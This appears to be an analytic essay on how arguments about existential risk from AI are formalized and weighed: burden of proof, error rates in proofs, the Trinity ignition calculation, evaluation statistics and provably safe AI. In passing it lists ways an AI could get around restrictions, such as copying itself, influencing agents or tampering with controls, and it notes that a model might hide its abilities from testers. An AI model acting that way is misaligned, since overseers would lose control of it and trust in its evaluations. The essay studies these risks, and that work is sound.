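Swoboda and colleagues noticed that academics had seldom set out the popular arguments against existential risk from AI carefully, and wrote premises for three of them. One is that talk about extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. They found little evidence of this distraction. Writing out the conclusion also makes it clear that the argument is about where people should direct their attention, so the risk could be real even if the argument succeeded.

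Another argument is that people will have many chances to intervene, for example by not building a superintelligence or by turning it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could rely on such chances once a superintelligence exists, because it could outwit them. In their version of the argument, the conclusion is only that people can prevent a catastrophe. Many people who worry about AI would agree with that and still expect people to miss their chances.

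The most instructive case is what they call the Argument from Human Frailty:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, such as recklessness or ignorance.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. They already have other good reasons to do so.
4. There is therefore little need to spend much on studying AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that people can do both, and may have to study takeover to find out which failings matter. They also offer a possible counterexample to the first premise, in which researchers each act responsibly but their results are dangerous when combined. A defender of the premise could call the lack of coordination a human failing too, but if every decision that contributes to a disaster counts as a failing, the premise is true of any technology and we learn nothing about AI from it.

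Swoboda and colleagues wrote these premises themselves, without trying to match any one critic's view exactly. One member of the group works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development. Their objections would be more convincing if the skeptics had first agreed that the premises represented their views.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract premises from nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast. Two models separately summarized what each guest said about the effects of AI and listed the guest's conclusions and premises. A third model compared their work and wrote the final version. The models sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgments. They also added premises that a guest's argument needed but the guest had not stated. About 76%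 of the 1,943 conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Guests left about 40% of definitions and 43% of value judgments unstated, but only 9% of facts.

The models then compared optimists and pessimists about existential risk to find the disagreements that would remain even if the two sides settled the others. Causal claims made up 40% of these disagreements but 29% of the premises, and forecasts made up 26% of the disagreements but 11% of the premises. Value judgments made up 11% of the disagreements. For example, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

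If this is right, evidence could settle more of the dispute than its tone suggests. A separate project in which opposing experts worked together for months also found that they disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts. But the extraction has weaknesses. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, but they checked the chains against summaries written by AI models. They did not check the later step of deciding where two guests disagreed. The models also filled in missing premises on the assumption that each guest was coherent, so a guest whose reasoning had a gap would look more rigorous on paper than in the interview.

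### A small mathematical model

A model can go further than premises by showing how much harm follows from how much error. Suppose an AI system manages 30 units of land, which it can use for farms, housing or forest. People need all three, so let their well-being be farms × housing × forest. The developers forget about forest and tell the system to maximize farms × housing. It starts with 4 units of farms, 4 of housing and 22 of forest, and a more capable system can convert more of the forest:

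| Forest converted | Farms | Housing | Forest left | System's score | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 22 | 16 | 352 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 16 | 49 | 784 |
| 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 18 | 13 | 13 | 4 | 169 | 676 |
| 22 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 225 | 0 |

At first the system makes people better off, so the goal would look fine in tests of a weak version. But a system that can convert all the forest reduces well-being to zero. Kovarik and colleagues cite a more general model from 2020, in which Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell show that leaving some human preferences out of an AI system's goal can be catastrophic once the system uses resources optimally.

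Anyone can now change an assumption and recalculate. Suppose the developers include forest but give it half its proper weight, so that the system maximizes farms × housing × √forest. It then chooses 12 units of farms, 12 of housing and 6 of forest, for a well-being of 864. This goal is also slightly wrong, but people end up far better off than they started. With a tenth of the proper weight, well-being falls to about 292, which is worse than at the start but well above zero. And if well-being were the sum of the three instead of the product, converting the forest would do no harm.

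The model therefore separates two meanings of "slightly wrong", leaving something out and giving it too little weight, which neither the sentence nor the premises did. But it leaves out other questions. Nobody in the model can object or turn the system off. Forest is a number, so the developers could fix the goal by adding one symbol, while in reality the hard part is saying what people value.

### Conditions for an informative model

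Kovarik and colleagues use the example of a rocket to show what a model must include. Alice is sure that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob objects that it points at the Moon's present position, and that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. Even a very inaccurate model could help them judge Bob's objection, unless it assumed that the Moon stood still.

They derive similar conditions from their four premises about extinction, and add one that applies to any argument. To help anyone judge those premises, a model must meet all of these:

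1. Its designers at least tried to represent reality with reasonable accuracy.
2. Things people care about, such as "human" and "harm", are not basic ingredients. A model in which the AI chooses between actions labeled "help" and "harm" tells us nothing.
3. The AI can change or dismantle almost anything.
4. Some outcomes represent human extinction.
5. The AI has at least one way around restrictions. It might influence other agents, copy itself, tamper with restrictions that are physically part of its world, or exploit something its designers did not know about.

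Rigorous theoretical results also require that a team of outstanding experts could find nearly optimal strategies for the AI and prove them nearly optimal. The land model meets this condition easily because it fails several of the other conditions, while the real world fails only this one.

The conditions conflict. If "human" is not a basic element of the model, the model has to build people out of smaller parts, and an AI that can rearrange those parts has far too many options for anyone to list. If the AI can also influence other agents, its best strategy depends on how they will react. And researchers can hardly calculate the effect of possibilities that the designers did not know about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that human extinction caused by AI might be invisible to current scientific methods, because theory may be too hard and the decisive experiments might require building the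 dangerous system.

Kovarik and colleagues raise a reasonable worry, but they do not prove that every informative model is too complicated. Their example gives some reason for hope, since a moving Moon makes the calculation harder but not impossible. Researchers can also sometimes prove something about all good strategies without finding the best one, as in the power-seeking theorems. Kovarik and colleagues accept that simpler models of separate parts of the problem could be informative. Experiments can help with some parts too, such as how often today's AI agents get around restrictions. Someone would still have to argue that the parts fit together, because a restriction that works against one system might fail when several cooperate.

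### Rigor or clarity

Alignment researchers disagree about how much rigor they should demand from one another. In one online discussion, a researcher complained that people on LessWrong had endorsed arguments that were wrong because they depended on unstated assumptions, such as that AI systems would be "rational agents". He said machine-learning researchers had noticed this and concluded that people on the forum badly overestimated their own understanding. He thought many of these arguments contained important ideas that formal work could rescue. He used "rigor" to mean either definitions and proofs or careful experiments, and he doubted that people could discuss a concept such as "optimization" clearly without one or the other.

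Others in the discussion answered that many books are clear and well argued without any proofs or experiments. They wanted forums to require clarity and treat rigor as a useful proxy for it. If forums reward the proxy, authors may add symbols that make nothing clearer, which is the risk Goodhart's law describes. Strict standards also keep people from pursuing some ideas, and that loss is invisible, unlike the progress that rigorous fields make.

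*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* is a good test case because it uses probabilities to argue that an informal argument for AI risk contains an error. The post opens with someone wondering how many children a stranger has. They reason that the number is a nonnegative 32-bit integer, and that almost all such integers are greater than a million, so the stranger probably has more than a million children. The mistake is to use a very broad description and ignore everything else we know about families. Anyone who predicts an AI system's behavior by counting possible goals can make the same mistake, as in the debate over the power-seeking theorems. Probability notation states the mistake exactly, but most readers will see it from the story alone, which supports those who ask only that arguments be clear.

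The complaint about unstated assumptions is still fair, because readers cannot question an assumption they haven't noticed. Writing assumptions down takes much less work than proving a theorem. One person in another discussion suggested a table listing the assumptions each approach to alignment needs, so that researchers could try to replace the least plausible ones. Someone else pointed out that formal methods don't test the assumptions they start from, so people would still have to do that.

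One researcher's rule of thumb was that a new idea can be rough, but people need to be more rigorous once there is a large literature and they keep talking past each other. This is sensible, though a formal version of an argument can also omit the useful advice, leaving someone else to supply it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes an essay by Alex Flint in four premises, ending with the premise that prudence demands precaution. It then objects that Flint does not say how researchers should justify and check their claims about safety, and proposes duties such as being open and deliberately trying to break one another's results.

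### Questions for any formalized argument

Readers can test which assumptions an argument depends on by removing them one at a time and checking whether the conclusion still follows. In the land model, the catastrophe no longer follows without the assumption that people need every kind of land. In Bensinger's argument, the conclusion depends mostly on the premise that turns the other claims into a prediction of ruin. These assumptions deserve most of a reader's attention, even if most of the text is about others.

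One test of a formal argument is whether its conclusion survives a small change. Giving forest half its proper weight, instead of none, turned a catastrophe into an improvement. Rice's theorem stops being an obstacle when the question is about one program instead of every program. Restating an argument can also change it. Carlsmith claims that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* matches this to the claim that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals. A single misaligned system would make the second claim true without showing that safe systems are much harder to build.

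A formal argument can hide its hardest claim in a definition. Readers can check for this by replacing a term with its definition. If "human failing" means any decision that contributes to a disaster, then the first premise about human frailty means only that AI disasters require decisions that contribute to them. In the podcast study, the models extracted from Yampolskiy's interview the premise that controlling superintelligence forever is like building a perpetual safety machine, and labeled it a definition. They also extracted the premise that perpetual motion machines are impossible. That premise bears on AI only if the comparison is right, which is what LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about.

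## How much doubt an argument can carry when the stakes are high

An argument about AI can pass all of these tests and still be wrong, and people often have to act before they find out. Courts handle this with a *burden of proof*, a rule about which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden, so a juror who thinks the defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, but doesn't have to believe the defendant is innocent.

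Belief in an argument's conclusion should depend only on how strong the argument is, but a decision to act on it should also depend on how bad each possible mistake would be. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, contrasts courts with emergency rooms, where doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks to miss as few real ones as possible. Someone can therefore doubt an argument that AI will cause a catastrophe and still want developers to slow down, while someone who finds it fairly convincing can oppose a pause because they expect a pause to make things worse.

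### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Suppose that experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability of disaster if the experts' argument is sound. Let X mean that the disaster happens, let A mean that the argument is sound, and let P(X|A) be the probability of X if A is true. Then:

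> P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a hundred risk of disaster, the total is:

> 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The total risk is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the experts' estimate of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw in the argument, so refining the experts' estimate would change the total very little. Ord and colleagues use a milder example, in which the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster if there is one are both one in a thousand, and get a total risk of just over one in a million.

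The same formula gives very different results for other arguments:

| Risk according to the argument | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9.99% |
| 99% | 50% | 10% | 54.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 5% | 14.5% |

A small chance of error hardly matters when an argument implies a moderate risk, but doubt lowers the estimate when the argument implies near-certain catastrophe, as Ord and colleagues also note. The last row could describe someone who reads an impossibility argument such as Landry's and thinks it is probably wrong. The argument still nearly triples that reader's estimate, from 5% to 14.5%. But this assumes the argument has a 10% chance of being sound, and failing to refute it is not enough to justify that number. If the chance were one in a thousand, the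 estimate would rise to only 5.1%.

The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. A mistake in a proof that pencils are harmless would not make pencils dangerous. For the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this number should be. For AI, the two sides were already arguing about roughly this number. The formula can't settle their dispute, but using it keeps either side from treating a refuted argument as proof of the opposite conclusion.

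A second argument helps if it would fail for different reasons. In the first example, two independent arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, would both fail only one time in a million, which would lower the total risk to about one in 90 million. Physicists at CERN similarly gave three arguments when critics worried that the collider might create black holes. They argued that such black holes would evaporate, that they could not be both stable and electrically neutral, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

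According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Three arguments cannot support that much confidence. Even if they were independent and each had only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, all three would be flawed one time in a billion.

### How often published proofs are wrong

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic for most papers. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical journals, which estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many papers with serious errors are never retracted, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher.

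The little data available suggests that serious errors are common even in mathematics papers. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, Lamport (2022) went through 84 reviews by the algebraist George Bergman, who read papers more carefully than most reviewers. Bergman had found serious errors in 28 of the papers, and in 11 the result itself was incorrect. The sample is small, comes mostly from one field and isn't random, and Lamport had to judge which errors were serious.

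Mathematical errors affect proofs more often than theorems. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects such cases, retells a story about David Hilbert's collected papers. The publishers found so many mistakes that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them, which took her three years. She could correct all but one of the papers without major changes to their theorems.

A recent check of a top journal fits this pattern. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Seven papers had left out assumptions without which a theorem was false, though nearly all of these slips were trivial. One theorem, for example, gave an upper bound proportional to the logarithm of a number ℓ, which fails when ℓ is 1 because the bound is then zero but the quantity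 it should limit is positive. By October 2026, people had submitted accepted formal proofs of 40 of the 50 corrected theorems. The team's translations were at first less reliable than the papers, since AI models found mistakes in 11 of them even after people had reviewed every one by hand.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI system that looks for mistakes in ordinary written proofs. In all 11 OpenAI papers it examined, OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes that OpenAI's own models had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions still held.

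*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify found an error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture that twelve rounds of checks by other AI models had missed. If each round had independently had a 50% chance of catching the error, all twelve would have missed it only about once in 4,000 cases. The models probably tended to miss the same kinds of error, so their twelve clean reports were much weaker evidence that the proof was correct than twelve independent checks would have been.

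Larger surveys are harder to interpret. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) used AI to check tens of thousands of mathematics papers and reported error rates from 3.6% to 13.6%, depending on the field. But it gives category theory's rate as 6.1% in some places and 0% in others, and the checker also made errors on four of the seven papers by Leonhard Euler that it lists as faulty. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a more careful survey of AI research, used an AI checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers, and experts confirmed 263 of them.

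If the safety argument in the first example had a one in three chance of being flawed, like the papers in Bergman's sample, the total risk would be about one in 300. That is probably too pessimistic, because many flaws don't change the conclusion. But arguments about AI also have premises about the world, and these error rates don't measure how often such premises are false.

### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

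Physicists once had to rely on a calculation to judge the risk of a global catastrophe. In 1942, a small group at Berkeley was discussing how to build an atomic bomb when Edward Teller asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who recounts the episode in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, calculated that the reaction was incredibly unlikely. Emil Konopinski later did a more detailed calculation.

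Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after the first test. For each temperature, they compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that electrons in the hot air would radiate away. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they assumed a dangerous value. The losses were always larger than the gains, but the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the temperature rose. In their summary, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, they call this decline the only disquieting feature and give the factor's lowest value as about 1.6.

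The ratio came that close to 1 only at around 100 billion degrees, and the bombs physicists were then considering could not heat enough air to that temperature. Even for much larger bombs, the three physicists found another way the air would lose energy. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental foundation.

A safety factor of 1.6, like any factor above 1, means that ignition is impossible if the calculation is right. It is not a probability. The remaining risk depended on whether the physicists had left something out, so it helped a great deal that they had exaggerated the dangers they knew about.

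Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. Before the first atomic bomb test, a physicist asked the mathematician Richard Hamming to check calculations of whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. According to Hamming's account, quoted in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, he replied that the arithmetic seemed correct, but he did not know whether the formulas for nuclear reactions were, since nobody could do experiments at those energies. The physicist said he wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics, so Hamming's check covered only the calculations.

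The physicists building the bomb were the ones who decided that the argument was good enough. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, later wrote that there was no evidence they had told civilian authorities about the question. In a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton recalled that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of that size comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

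Horgan gives the probability of ignition as one in three million, but it is doubtful that anyone calculated such a figure. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's reply from the 1970s: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Bethe was right about the atmosphere. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory confirmed that no nuclear explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans. Even if the oceans had contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, igniting them would have taken a bomb of 20 million megatons.

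But the physicists of 1942 had less reason to be certain than Bethe's answer suggests. They also thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, but this turned out to be very difficult. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Outsiders could not easily check the argument about the atmosphere for similar gaps, because the 1946 report stayed secret until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

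Some people want a calculation like this for AI safety. In one online discussion, someone proposed a prize for proving that nobody can guarantee the alignment of increasingly capable AI systems, and imagined a senator confronting the head of an AI company with the proof. Another person replied that the company head would say the proof's assumptions did not apply to the company's systems. Others pointed out that mathematical prizes usually reward a disproof as well, and that a developer could accept the theorem and still be 99.9% sure that a system was safe.

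The prize would also reward a different kind of result from the physicists' argument that a particular disaster could not happen. The winner would have shown that nobody can rule a disaster out. Such a theorem would stop a project only if people had already agreed that developers must prove their systems safe. That requirement alone would stop developers until they had a proof, whether or not one was possible.

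### A weak argument for stopping and a strong one for going ahead

In *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), several researchers discussed who should have the burden of proof. One argued that if someone could turn on a powerful AI system today, a fairly rough argument that it was dangerous would be enough reason not to. The same researcher thought an argument for turning it on would have to be much stronger, with a small set of very likely assumptions that together guarantee there would be no catastrophe.

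A simple calculation shows where the asymmetry comes from. Suppose that a system would bring a benefit G if all goes well and a loss L if it causes a catastrophe, and that p is the probability of catastrophe. If waiting costs nothing, people should go ahead only if:

> p < G / (G + L)

Someone deciding whether to go ahead with an AI system can accept any risk below 50% if the loss would be as large as the benefit. If the loss would be 999 times as large, the risk has to be below one in a thousand. A one in a thousand chance that the system is unsafe is then enough to justify waiting, so going ahead requires more than 99.9% confidence that it is safe.

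Waiting can be risky too, as another participant pointed out, because powerful AI might prevent other catastrophes. Suppose that without the system there is a 1% chance of an equally bad disaster, such as a pandemic, and that a safe system would prevent it. If the benefit and loss stay the same, the acceptable risk rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The asymmetry therefore depends on what else might go wrong in the meantime and on whether other developers would also wait.

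The same participant distinguished two claims that people often confuse. The first is that it would be irresponsible to build powerful AI without something close to a proof that it will be beneficial. The second is that catastrophe is nearly inevitable without such a proof. The participant was unsure about the first claim and did not see how it would affect anyone's decisions, since someone would probably deploy advanced AI with less than the desired confidence anyway. They rejected the second because they expected smaller failures to appear before any fatal one, so that people could notice and fix the cause.

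One researcher argued that only a proof could show that an AI system is safe. He compared AI to a genie that grants wishes literally and is clever enough to find any loophole. A few tests and an intuitive argument would not convince him that a wish was safe, because the genie would think of possibilities he had missed. This is a good reason not to rely on ordinary testing, but requiring a proof assumes that the system searches for loopholes with nearly unlimited skill.

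Even a proof that a system is safe may use the wrong specification. By the formula for flawed arguments, if there is a 1% chance that it does, the proof cannot on its own justify 99.9% confidence, unless the system would probably be safe even if the specification were wrong.

### Extraordinary claims and vivid disasters

Critics such as the investor Marc Andreessen reply that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen called the fear of AI catastrophe unscientific and asked what testable hypothesis the people who hold it had and what would prove them wrong. This is a reasonable standard for belief. No technology has destroyed humanity so far, so anyone who thinks AI probably will needs strong evidence.

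It is less convincing as a standard for action. A person can reject the claim that AI will probably kill everyone and still think that the risk is 2%. Anyone who wants to dismiss that risk has to argue for a much lower number, which is also a strong claim about systems that nobody has built yet. Price similarly asks whether commentators who dismiss the danger have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong, given how bad a mistake would be.

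Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. NASA officials demanded better reasons for a delay, the engineers' own managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one in 100,000 per launch, while engineers surveyed afterward put it at about one in 100. The case shows what can happen when people who warn of danger have to prove it, but not how often such warnings are right, because few people remember launches that were delayed unnecessarily.

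Acting on a weak argument can also kill people. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany shut down nuclear plants and for years burned more coal than it otherwise would have, and coal pollution causes many deaths. Suppose better medicine from advanced AI would save a million lives a year. Delaying it for ten years would then mean ten million more deaths. If the delay removed a one in a thousand risk of killing eight billion people, it would save eight million lives on average, so it would do slightly more harm than good. Counting the future generations who would never be born if everyone died reverses the result, but people disagree about how much weight to give those generations.

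Another problem is that anyone can describe a terrible disaster. If every story about human extinction deserved special treatment, people would have to stop almost everything. Suppose there were such a story about each of a hundred unrelated technologies, and each story had a 1% chance of being true. Banning all the technologies would stop about 99 harmless ones for every dangerous one. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* makes a related complaint about scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a story about rapid AI progress supplemented by forecasting models. The post argues that a story is not evidence, because someone can always write another with a different ending.

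Ord and colleagues answer the general objection with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can rule out that this would destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel. A disaster deserves attention only if the action could plausibly cause it and inaction could not just as plausibly do the same. Price adds that people should consider the expertise of those who raise the concern. He thinks the objection hardly applies to AI, because many leading researchers take the danger seriously and their estimates are far from tiny.

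Both answers help with pencils and cranks but are less useful when experts disagree. People who oppose a pause in AI development can also describe a plausible disaster, in which the most careful developers stop and the least careful take the lead. These two dangers do not automatically cancel the way they do for the pencil, so someone has to compare them. Looking at the size of the possible loss doesn't help, because both sides say that everyone might die.

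### How much evidence AI policy should wait for

Lawmakers have faced the same choice. In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. He agreed that the state should not wait for a disaster, but wanted rules informed by empirical analysis of what AI systems can do and where they are heading. Others who favor *evidence-based AI policy* ask about *marginal risk*, which is how much danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as a search engine.

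The best case for waiting is that people who regulate a danger they don't understand are likely to regulate the wrong thing. A rule based on a mistaken guess costs money, and it may make the public feel safe while the real problem grows. Such rules are also hard to repeal, and large companies can afford to comply with them more easily than small ones. Evidence about actual harms would let lawmakers choose measures that work.

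*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the best case against waiting for more evidence before regulating AI. Lawmakers who demand too much evidence before acting may never get it, because some of it becomes available only through regulation. AI companies know the most about their own systems and can choose what to study and publish. The paper agrees that policy should rest on evidence, but warns that people could call for more research just to delay action. Tobacco companies did this for decades, insisting that scientists had not yet proved that smoking causes cancer.

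Others would put the burden of proof on the companies. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that in high-risk industries with mature safety practices, developers and manufacturers have to show that their activities keep risks below an acceptable level. *Shifting the burden of proof* applies this to tests for dangerous abilities. The post argues that developers should have to provide evidence that a model is safe, whereas some testers now assume it is safe unless they find evidence of danger.

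That evidence can be very expensive. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, observes that evaluators can easily show that a model is able to do something, but seldom show rigorously that it isn't. Suppose they run n independent trials and the model never does the dangerous thing. To be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than a fraction p of cases, they need:

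> (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

That means 299 trials for a rate of one in a hundred, 2,995 for one in a thousand, and about 3 million for one in a million. The paper describes a method that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent, but a rate of one in a million would still take more than a million trials. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model isn't hiding what it can do.

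Either side can demand evidence that the other cannot produce. A lawmaker who wants proof of catastrophic harm may get it only from a catastrophe, and one who requires tests to rule out a one-in-a-million failure in effect bans the system. The strength of argument people should demand for a measure depends on how much harm the measure would do if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Making companies report serious incidents does little harm and produces evidence, so a rough argument can justify it. A 2025 California law of this kind requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Stopping development for years would do far more harm, so its supporters need a correspondingly better argument, including reasons to think that a pause would lower the risk.

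People who prefer to wait also have to say what evidence they are waiting for. If they expect smaller failures to give warning before a fatal one, they can name which failures would count as warnings and commit to acting if they occur. Otherwise they can explain away each new incident, however much evidence accumulates.

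## What it takes to argue that an AI system is safe

If developers have to show that an AI system is safe before they use it, someone has to decide what counts as showing it. Some researchers want a mathematical proof, while others want a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear plant operators in Britain have written safety cases for decades, and AI companies have started to write them.

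### Proof as the only guarantee

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that only proof can guarantee control over AGI. They observe that proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check. The checker for Metamath, a simple proof system, takes about 300 lines of code. However intelligent a machine is, it cannot prove a falsehood. People could therefore ask an AI system they don't trust to write a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, then run the program only if the proof passes the check. George Necula introduced this idea, known as *proof-carrying code*, in 1998.

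Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce the rule. Computer chips, drones and machines that make DNA would act only when given a proof that the action was allowed. Someone who downloaded a powerful AI model then couldn't use it for a forbidden purpose, because no suitable chip would run it.

Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect to prove much about neural networks, which they consider too messy. In their proposal, AI would discover how to do a task, and people would use other AI tools to turn that knowledge into ordinary code that a machine can verify. People would still write the specification, with help from AI. They would start with modest goals, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without a valid password, and leave "don't drive humanity extinct" for later.

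The subtitle of their paper calls this the only path to controllable AGI, which is more than the argument supports. A proof may be the only way to guarantee that a system is under control, but a system can be under control without a guarantee. Some supporters also say that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, every safety property that a system has can be proved. But the theorem covers only statements that are true under every interpretation of the axioms. A program might search for a counterexample to some conjecture about whole numbers and delete the user's files if it finds one. If the conjecture is true but does not follow from the accepted axioms, the program is safe, but nobody can prove its safety from those axioms. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that such conjectures exist. The supporters' better argument is that engineers can avoid such programs and design systems that people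 can verify.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a wider family of methods. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, count the 2023 proposal as one member of it. Every method in the family has these parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
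- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves a limit on the probability that it does not.

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. Scientists need such machines, but a terrorist could use one to make a virus. The world model describes how the structure of molecules leads to disease. The specification requires the machine to reject any sequence usable for making a pathogen or toxin. For each order, the verifier has to show that the risk of harm stays below a set limit. The AI system that designs the sequences can be as complicated as its developers like, because the verifier examines only the proposed sequence.

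Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no world model. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4, someone has proved that it agrees with the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

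A proof inherits any errors in the world model. Suppose that the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and that someone has proved the system safe for n steps according to the model. Then:

> P(the system is really safe for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this gives at least 99% for 10,000 steps (about three hours at one step a second) but only 37% for a million steps (about twelve days). Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. That helps most if people also check the model against what has happened since and correct it, because otherwise the same errors keep adding up.

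### What a DNA machine would have to prove

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) quotes a critique by Andrew Dickson, who does not expect strong proofs about the physical world. He says people will at best get proofs about rough approximations of it, over short periods. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to check the landing computer's design for bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

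Dickson thinks biology is much harder still. To predict precisely what a new virus would do, people would need to simulate it and a human body in molecular detail, starting from complete data about both. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell.

Nora Ammann, who helped write the 2024 paper, agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but says the model can be cautious instead of precise. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if nobody knows the exact temperature. Such a model is an *overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that could happen and usually for some things that could not. To test whether a virus could infect people, Ammann would check whether any of its proteins, paired with any protein on the surface of human cells, could let the virus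 in. If no pair could, the virus could not infect anyone. But the test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This answers the objection that people would have to simulate a whole body, but it covers only one kind of harm. A toxin can kill without any virus entering a cell, and a virus that infects only wheat could cause a famine. Each rule added to cover such cases would probably also reject more of the useful sequences.

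Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's post, says that he and Tegmark meant a biosafety board, not the machine, to decide which DNA is safe. The board would list approved sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. But their 2023 paper said that AI for biochemical design would not synthesize anything unless it was "provably safe for humans", so critics had some reason to read the proposal differently. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving something safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

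The three specifications leave people with different things to judge:

| What the proof would show | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|
| The sequence will not harm anyone | Whether the model of viruses and human bodies is right |
| No protein in the virus can let it into a human cell | Whether the model of proteins is right, and which other harms matter |
| The sequence is on the approved list | Which sequences belong on the list |

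Engineers could probably build the machine with the approved list. It would be useful, because no argument from an AI system could get it to make smallpox. But the board would have to decide without a proof what is safe.

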